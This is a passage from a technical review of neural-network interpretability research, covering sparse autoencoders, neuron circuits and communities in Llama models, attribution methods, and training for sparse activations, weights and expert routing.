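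The circular representation of the days of the week is a more direct test, because the circle has an obvious use and does not reduce to independent directions. Defenders can reasonably widen "feature" to include planes and curves, as some definitions already do, but they then give up the idea that a list of directions is enough. The chess example shows that knowledge without an explicit representation is possible, but not that language models contain much of it. Anyone making a safety argument based on a complete list would still have to rule out such knowledge.

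### Uses that do not require canonical units

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A small dictionary may be better for summarizing what a layer represents, and a large one for finding a rare topic. This advice makes sense if researchers use a dictionary for exploration, forming hypotheses from its items and testing them with other experiments. Researchers also use dictionary items to trace circuits, as they do with neurons.

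How much a wrong or missing dictionary item matters depends on the claim. One item that reliably detects a topic and changes the model's behaviour appropriately is enough to show that the model represents the topic somewhere, even if another dictionary would divide the topic differently. Showing that a model does not represent something would require knowing that the dictionary is complete, and the experiments on artificial data suggest that rare features are the most likely to be missing.

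When work relies on particular dictionary items, Zhang and Wang recommend first checking the most active ones for mixed meanings and near-duplicates. A comparison with a restricted autoencoder requires little more than a second training run and can show whether a good score depends on what the dictionary learned. To check for absorption, researchers collect examples of a concept independently and see where its item fails to fire.

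## Groups of neurons as units

A sparse autoencoder describes a network using components that the network does not have. Researchers can instead keep the original neurons and look for small groups that work as one unit, whose members may lie in one layer or several. In a transformer, later layers receive the sum of the group's contributions through the residual stream.

A group of neurons can represent something more specific than any of its members does. Suppose neurons A, B and C each output 1 for the phrase "social security", and each also outputs 1 for some other phrases for which the remaining two output 0. A later neuron that computes ReLU(A + B + C − 2) outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for the other phrases. A, B and C are each polysemantic, but the later neuron uses them together to detect one phrase.

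### Sparse probing

One early way to find such groups was the sparse probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations a, and a k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons:

score = w · a + c, with at most k nonzero weights in w

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the tense of a verb. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by

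F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and the recall R is the share of true cases that it finds.

In the early layers, they found real groups like the one above. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases, some of which activated them even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at a given token, so their features never occur together.

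A probe that needs several neurons has not necessarily found one unit. A probe for athletes might use one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on, with only one active for each athlete. The three "social security" neurons, in contrast, are active together. A probe for living female footballers is harder to interpret because it might combine separate neurons for living people, women and football, which would also be active together even though each represents something different.

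Probes also show only that neurons carry information. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score. A sparse probe may omit a neuron that the network uses if another neuron carries the same information.

When Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron that responds to French text to zero, the prediction error on French rose by 8 percent in the smallest model. Removing a similar neuron in the largest model raised it by only 0.2 percent. One neuron evidently matters less in a model with more than 500,000 of them, so tests on larger models have to remove neurons in groups.

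### Attribution and ablation

The MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form more than 100 billion pairs, so researchers can't test every possible group by removing it (ablation). Instead, they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, a method called attribution, and then ablate only the neurons with the largest estimates.

Let m measure the behaviour of interest, such as how far the logit of the correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one. If a neuron's activation is v on one input and v′ on a comparison input, the simplest estimate of its effect is

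(v − v′) × (gradient of m with respect to v)

This can be badly wrong when m is not linear. Suppose m = ReLU(v − 1), v′ = 0 and v = 2, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at v = 2 is 1, which gives an estimate of 2, while the gradient at v = 0 gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over the path from v′ to v. Here the gradient is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is ½ and the estimate is 1, which matches the true effect. The method takes several passes through the network, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models.

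A newer method, RelP, needs only one pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Swish(z) is z times 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and RelP holds the second factor at its value for the current input. Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two values computed from the same input. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6, and multiplying it by x gives 18, twice the output of 9. RelP halves the gradient at each such product to avoid this double counting.

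The highest-ranked neurons form a candidate circuit C. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested circuits with two standard scores. Both use ablation to the average, which replaces a neuron's activation with its mean over a dataset:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the result for the full model, and m(∅) is the result when every candidate neuron is set to its average activation. For m(C), only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, and for m(M without C), only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task. If m(M) = 5, m(∅) = 1, m(C) = 4.6 and m(M without C) = 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness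 is 0.1.

Both scores are necessary because networks can contain backups. If two separate groups can each do the task alone, a circuit that contains one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit leaves out the other group.

### Subject–verb agreement in 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. They used four sentence patterns, including simple ones such as "The parents", which needs *are*, and harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs *does* even though the nearest noun is plural. They paired each sentence with one whose subject differed in number, and m was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each pattern and tested them on 40 new pairs.

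Arora and colleagues' results depended on two decisions, the more important of which was what to treat as neurons. They used the MLP activations, which have a privileged basis, whereas earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the axes of the MLP layer's output. When both were attributed with integrated gradients, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs.

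The size of this difference makes sense because each neuron in an MLP layer generally writes to all 4,096 axes of the output. A circuit made of neurons needs one unit to capture that neuron's contribution, but a circuit made of output axes may need thousands. The earlier comparisons therefore made neurons look far less sparse than they are.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still needed somewhat more components than circuits made of dictionary items. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. So most of the improvement came from the choice of activations, and the rest from the attribution method. RelP also slightly improved circuits made from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, so its benefit is not specific to neurons.

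The main findings also held when the researchers chose neurons without using the paired sentences. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits built from activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, and were competitive with autoencoder circuits.

The 200 neurons do not account for everything the model does in these sentences, because the ablations replaced only MLP neurons and the attention heads kept moving information between words. Agreement in fixed sentence patterns is also a narrow task. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

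### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To see whether neurons could reveal steps in a model's reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used attribution to find 257 influential neurons. From these, they picked out 23 that seemed relevant based on Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model had found the same six groups using transcoders.

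They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, a technique called steering. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, usually in a way that fitted the group's label, while steering the "state" group did not change it. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

This supports the labels, but the researchers had considerable freedom. They chose 23 of the 257 neurons by reading descriptions and could choose a different steering strength for each group. Some labels are also imprecise. The Dallas group has two neurons, one with a description mainly about Houston and the other with a description covering various places in Texas.

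The most influential "say a capital" neuron provides clearer evidence. Its description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from *Austin* to *Texas*. The neuron therefore has much the same effect across many states. The result also shows that the model identifies the state internally, in a separate step from naming the capital.

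### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Another group of neurons in the same family of models performs arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers sums such as 6 + 8 and questions such as which month is six months after August. For the month question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the 12 months as points around a circle and could have found the answer by moving around that circle.

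The evidence comes from copying parts of the model's internal state from one question to another. The researchers trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry a particular quantity, such as the starting month. Just before the MLP step of layer 18, they could separately transfer the starting month and the number of months to add, and just after it, they could transfer the result. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer *February*.

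To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each neuron's write direction d lies within the directions R that carry the result:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

For addition, R has 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a random write direction would score about √(16/4096) = 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86 percent. The neurons that scored above 0.4 for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28, except for one neuron for hours.

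The 28 neurons divide into clusters, each of which represents the sum in cycles of a particular length: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the cluster for cycles of 20 indicates a remainder of 2, which leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 as possible sums below 100. The cluster for cycles of 50 indicates a remainder of 22, which leaves 22 and 72, so 22 is the only sum that fits both.

A cluster represents its remainder as an angle in a plane. For remainders modulo 5, each extra unit adds 72 degrees, so a remainder of 2 lies at 144 degrees. No neuron has to write in exactly that direction. For example, a neuron that writes at 90 degrees with an activation of 0.59 and one that writes at 180 degrees with an activation of 0.81 add up to a vector at 144 degrees. The cluster as a whole therefore represents the remainder.

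Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and they write in opposite directions. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. This is good evidence that the pair has the function its activations suggest, because losing parity should cause this kind of error.

The group is probably incomplete. Most of the drop from 95 to 86 percent came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons that track long cycles. The study also covered only one model and only questions that require counting forwards.

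### Searching for groups without choosing a task

All these groups came from tasks that researchers had chosen, and a model's own units need not match human tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for neurons that repeatedly matter together in ordinary text. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about 500,000 chosen to include behaviours likely to depend on few neurons. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

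|activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction|

and kept the five highest in each layer. As a check, they applied this score to questions from the addition study. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons for ordinary sums, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays.

The researchers then built a graph in which each point is a neuron and each link joins two neurons that made the lists together unusually often. The strength of a link depends on how far the number of joint appearances exceeds what chance predicts, because raw counts would be misleading. Two neurons that each made the list on a million of the ten million prompts would appear together about 100,000 times by chance. For two that each made it on 1,000 prompts, chance predicts only 0.1 joint appearances, so 50 would be remarkable.

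The researchers used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities, groups of neurons strongly linked to each other. They ran it at six settings, which produce coarser or finer groups, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 "always-on" neurons separately because these were among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts.

They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. Let p be the model's normal prediction, C a community and S some or all of the layers that contain its members. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new prediction q departs from p:

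D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the model was certain of a token, an ablation that halves the token's probability gives a divergence of 0.69, and one that lowers it to 95 percent gives 0.05. A community explains the contribution of layers S to a prediction if it passes three tests.

| Test | What the researchers set to zero in S | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
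| Necessity: D(p ‖ p without C) | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency: D(p ‖ p with only C) | Everything except the community and always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity: D(p ‖ p without S) | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test rules out cases where a community seems sufficient only because its layer has no effect on the prediction. In such a layer, removing nearly all the neurons would change nothing, whichever community was kept.

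### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after the article *an*. Its main members are six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. On 8,000 prompts that ended in *an*, removing these six produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

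Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. The other neurons in these layers apparently make the prediction worse when the community is missing. For a minority of prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", the prediction hardly depended on the community.

The members are largely interchangeable. On 100 of the prompts, the researchers kept each possible combination of the six in turn, along with the always-on neurons.

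| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although removing all six ruins the prediction. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

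### Does importance show that a neuron has one meaning?

Ablating a neuron on agreement sentences shows only what it does in those sentences. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars might pass such a test on pictures of cats and another on pictures of cars. Small circuits are also compatible with superposition. If a layer stores thousands of features but only a few are present in a given input, only a few groups of neurons will matter for that input, even if every neuron belongs to many groups.

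Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of its expert neurons' activations on each pass, the prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This shows that few neurons matter much at once. The neurons that remained could differ from one pass to the next, so the result does not show that each of them always matters for the same reason.

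To find out why, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in different contexts and which later neurons use its output, and sorted the patterns into "modes", each with one role in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Others were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. This is much better evidence than importance alone because it includes how later neurons use the activation, but the number of modes depends on how finely the method separates them.

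Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could also tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random, which makes the task easier. Predicting the activation at each token was harder. Replacing strong activations with the predicted ones repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

A neuron with one role can appear to have several. One of the addition neurons responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. June is the sixth month, so the sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3, and the neuron belongs to the cluster for cycles of 10. Someone reading these prompts might instead list times and months as separate meanings. Feucht and colleagues tested these neurons only on questions that involve addition, so the neurons could have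 other uses.

There is better evidence that the community for *an* has a single role, because its prompts came from general text. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of them ended in *an*. This evidence does not establish that each neuron in the community has a single role. Leiden places each neuron in only one community at each setting, so it cannot show that a neuron also works with a different group.

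A group can also represent something that each member represents only in part. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The fact is then distributed across the group, while each neuron still has a meaning people can recognise.

### What the unexplained prompts imply

Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts. A single community explained the contributions of at least four layers on 8.7 percent of the prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 6.7 percent.

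Some of these successes are probably due to chance, because the method tries thousands of communities and many combinations of layers. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers. In a smaller experiment, the shuffled communities explained 2.9 percent of prompts and the real ones 9.9 percent. Communities built from activations without gradients did no better than the shuffled ones, so strong activation is evidently a poor guide to which neurons work together on a prediction.

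A prompt counts as explained if it is explained in just one of the 32 layers, so even the explained prompts are only partly explained. Most of the explained behaviours are simple. At one of the six settings, a language model classified the communities by function. Common phrases, suppressing particular words, formatting and grammar accounted for 86 percent of the prompts that these communities explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, accounted for 2.9 percent of the explained prompts, which is well under 1 percent of all the held-out prompts.

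The method may have missed small groups of neurons for the remaining 90 percent of prompts, so the result doesn't show that most predictions lack them. Shilov and colleagues note that the discovery data may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the gradients may rank the wrong neurons highly, and Leiden may separate neurons that work together. The method also examines only the last token, so it misses neurons that contribute at earlier tokens.

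The sufficiency test is also limited because it allows only one community at a time. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found one neuron in layer 21 that belonged to the Texas group and another that belonged to the "say a capital" group. If the model needs both, keeping only one group in that layer will spoil the answer, and neither will count as sufficient. A prediction could therefore depend on very few neurons and remain unexplained. Predictions that combine several ideas are the most likely to fail this way, which may partly explain why simple behaviours dominate.

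Coverage also depends on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues and to Cammarata, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The community study drew its discovery and test prompts from the same mixture of sources, so its coverage could be quite different on unusual prompts.

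Testing two or three communities together would show how many of the unexplained prompts depend on combinations of small groups. If these combinations covered many more prompts than shuffled combinations of the same size, much of the gap would come from testing communities one at a time. If they did not, the search may have missed the relevant groups, or those predictions may depend on many neurons that each contribute a little.

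## Training networks whose neurons work as units

The networks discussed so far were trained only to perform well, and researchers looked for units afterwards. Researchers can also change the training to try to make features line up with neurons, and see which changes succeed. They have tried limiting how many neurons are active at once, how many connections each neuron has, and how many neurons process each token.

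### SoLU and the features it hid

One early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU in language models with a function called SoLU:

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z)

SoLU multiplies each of a layer's weighted sums by its softmax share, so large sums suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, but one spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. This creates pressure during training to put features on single neurons.

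Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the spread, removed this loss. The researchers then judged neurons without knowing which model they came from, spending a minute or two on each. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. Each figure comes from only 60 neurons, so the difference in the 64-layer model could easily be chance.

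LayerNorm also reversed SoLU's shrinking of features spread across several neurons. SoLU turns the sums (4, 0, 0, 0) into activations of length about 3.8, and the sums (1, 1, 0, 0) into activations of length about 0.5. LayerNorm then rescales both to length 2. Later layers therefore receive the spread-out feature at full strength, but a researcher who looks at the activations before LayerNorm sees only small numbers.

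Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to *left* and *right*. Many more of its weak activations were on unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it, but the examples were sorted informally by one researcher who knew which were which. The team later became more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

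### Why one active neuron can still have two meanings

Bricken and colleagues tested the extreme case by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since features can't overlap across several active neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

Their explanation uses a network with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally likely and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and gives each of the other three tokens a probability of ⅓ when it is off. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are always possible, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore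 favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

The result depends on the loss function. If the network minimised the squared error of its predicted probabilities, both arrangements would score ½. The result also depends on the network having too few neurons, because with one neuron for each feature the loss would be zero. A network with sparse activations might therefore have monosemantic neurons if it also had enough neurons.

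### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the combination of sparse activations and many neurons on natural language. They trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps only the K largest activations for each token. The residual stream has 256 dimensions. The researchers tried seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit, which makes 35 models. Every 1,000 steps, they reset the neurons that almost never fired.

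If M is the width divided by 256, the final loss roughly follows

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. In the widest model with K = 8, however, 23 percent of the neurons were dead, meaning they almost never fired. The researchers therefore chose a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active on each token.

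To measure interpretability, researchers had a language model describe each of 100 random neurons based on the text that activated it most. The language model then used each description to separate ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
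| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Guessing scores 0.5. Most of the improvement comes from TopK, since extra width alone helped only a little. But the layer has to be eight times as wide as a dense model's to reach the same loss.

The score may overstate the difference, because neurons score higher for being narrow as well as for having one meaning. The average neuron in the sparse model fires on about one token in a thousand, which makes its active passages easier to pick out. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons more closely and found a recognisable concept for every one, such as loud noises or verbs of planning. This supports the result, though they made the judgements themselves. One neuron fires on *lesson* near the end of a story, and its output weights promote *day* and *that*, as in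 "learned a lesson that day".

The researchers also looked for the neurons responsible for particular predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives *eat* a probability of 98 percent. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero preserved 96 percent of that probability. Removing those 11 cut it to a fifth of its normal value, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changed it. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and setting its activation to a large negative value made *eat* much less likely and unrelated verbs such as *spin* more likely.

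They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95 percent of the probability, and the median was 12. Some of these circuits leave out backup neurons that can make the same prediction. For example, three neurons were enough to predict *mirror*, but removing them left 90 percent of its probability intact. The small sizes are also less surprising because at most 40 neurons in the whole model are active on any token. The study gives no circuit sizes for the dense models, so it doesn't show how much sparsity reduced circuit size.

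### Testing dictionaries against known neurons

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct units, so researchers can't check whether a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has found them. In the Sparse Transformer, every MLP output is a sum of at most eight known write directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on the middle layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active items. For each true write direction vᵢ, they found the closest learned direction dⱼ and averaged the cosines:

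score = average over i of [max over j of cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)]

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. For comparison, the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with a given target. The transcoder also scored higher with other values of K and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

The autoencoder did badly even though the data fit its assumptions exactly. The researchers think this is because it is trained only on the layer's output, which it can rebuild from directions that the layer doesn't use. A transcoder must predict the output from the layer's input, so its directions must also fit the layer's computation.

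Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only partly, since at a cosine of 0.709 about half of a direction's squared length is perpendicular to the direction it should match. The test also suits transcoders, because they assume that each unit has one read direction and one write direction, as the neurons in this network do. The ranking might differ in a network whose units are planes or groups of neurons.

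### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The researchers then used the same layer to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons and no TopK to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192 neurons. They trained it only on pairs of inputs and outputs, minimising squared error, and not on predicting text. After 50,000 steps its normalised error was 0.078, so it imitated the sparse layer fairly well.

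To see where the sparse neurons had gone, they calculated

a(s | t) ∝ average activation of dense neuron s when sparse neuron t is active

and scaled the values for each t to sum to 1. On average, about 20 dense neurons held 80 percent of a sparse neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that fired on *own*, *they*, *together* and *upon* and promoted, respectively, body parts, verbs, *again* or *in*, and expressions of time.

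The figure of 150 may be too high. Eight sparse neurons are usually active at once, so if a dense neuron responds to only one of them, this measure also attributes the response to the other seven. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together share more dense neurons. Two that always fired together would get identical values of a(s | t) whatever the dense layer did. The finding is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction that features share neurons when they rarely occur together.

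The weights show more clearly that the dense neurons blend the sparse ones. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to each dense neuron, counting stronger links more heavily. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But a layer with 1,024 neurons could hardly imitate one with 8,192 without blending them, and a dense model trained directly on stories might have different features.

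### Sparse weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons, which TopK does not restrict. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The zeroed weights still receive updates, so they can return if they grow large enough. The researchers tightened the limit gradually over roughly the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

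Sparse weights make the axes of the residual stream matter, even though no ordinary activation function acts there. A neuron that reads the direction (1, 0) needs one nonzero weight. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same neuron must read (0.71, 0.71), which takes two nonzero weights. A network with few nonzero weights therefore benefits from putting each feature on a single axis.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a search procedure found a circuit, a small set of components that could still do the task with all other components fixed at their average activations. The researchers measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its components. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

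One circuit uses nine connections to choose the quotation mark that closes a string. A neuron in the first layer detects both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the network. For this reason, the researchers hope that people could eventually find such circuits without choosing a task first.

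Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the full model did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the researchers had predicted. Predicting new errors is stronger evidence for the circuit than reproducing the answers used to find it.

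A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. This can happen because the search selects any small set of components that can do the task, whether or not the full model uses them in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely harmed performance, but they agree that replacing components with their averages is an imperfect test.

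Some neurons in these circuits are not monosemantic, because they respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. In harder tasks, a concept often spreads over several components that also serve other functions. The earlier study of single weights likewise found simple rules for only a minority of the weights in sparse models.

Making a model sparser at a fixed size simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Sparse models are hard to scale because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently, but scattered zeros waste that capacity. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits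 simple. It proposes either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

### Sparse routing and experts

In mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse for reasons of efficiency, a router selects a few experts (blocks of neurons) for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i and is zero for experts it doesn't select. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study from April 2026, tested whether this makes neurons less polysemantic. They trained sparse probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, on 12 mixture-of-experts and dense models.

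A single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model often identified a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons to do as well. Total size does not seem to explain this, because a model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Models with sparser routing also did better. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B, which runs about 6 percent.

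The method probably exaggerates the difference. It tests an expert only on the tokens that the router sends there, and it reports the result for the best expert in the best layer. Suppose nine in ten of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept. A probe that always predicts that the concept is present then has an F1 score of 0.95, even if no neuron represents anything. Sparser routing filters the tokens more strongly and usually offers more experts to choose from, so the method could also partly explain the trend. A fairer comparison would test each neuron on all text and count it as silent on tokens its expert doesn't receive. Such a comparison might help explain why Cammarata found no clear difference between the two kinds of model.

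Herbst and colleagues also propose treating the whole expert as a unit. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, a language model wrote a one-sentence description based on the text where the expert added the most to the residual stream. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8 for predicting which passages activated the expert. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another handles the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

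To check the effects of 30 experts in one model, the researchers wrote sentences in which one word should activate a particular expert and the expert should promote the next word. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should act on *the* and promote *room*. On sentences written for it, an expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word, but on sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80 percent of the time. The model runs eight experts on each token, so every selected expert is in the top eight, and the result mainly confirms that the descriptions predict the router's choices. Switching the experts off would test their effects more directly.

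An expert can have a coherent function, and experts are useful for finding where a kind of work happens, but they are better described as groups of units than as single units of representation. A neuron can only add more or less of one write direction, whereas an expert contains many neurons and can write different vectors on different inputs. Later layers could distinguish those vectors, so the expert for Iranian geography may well contain separate units for particular places.

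Experts can also be much smaller. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each one to a single neuron with no activation function, so that the layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ (wᵢ · x) vᵢ

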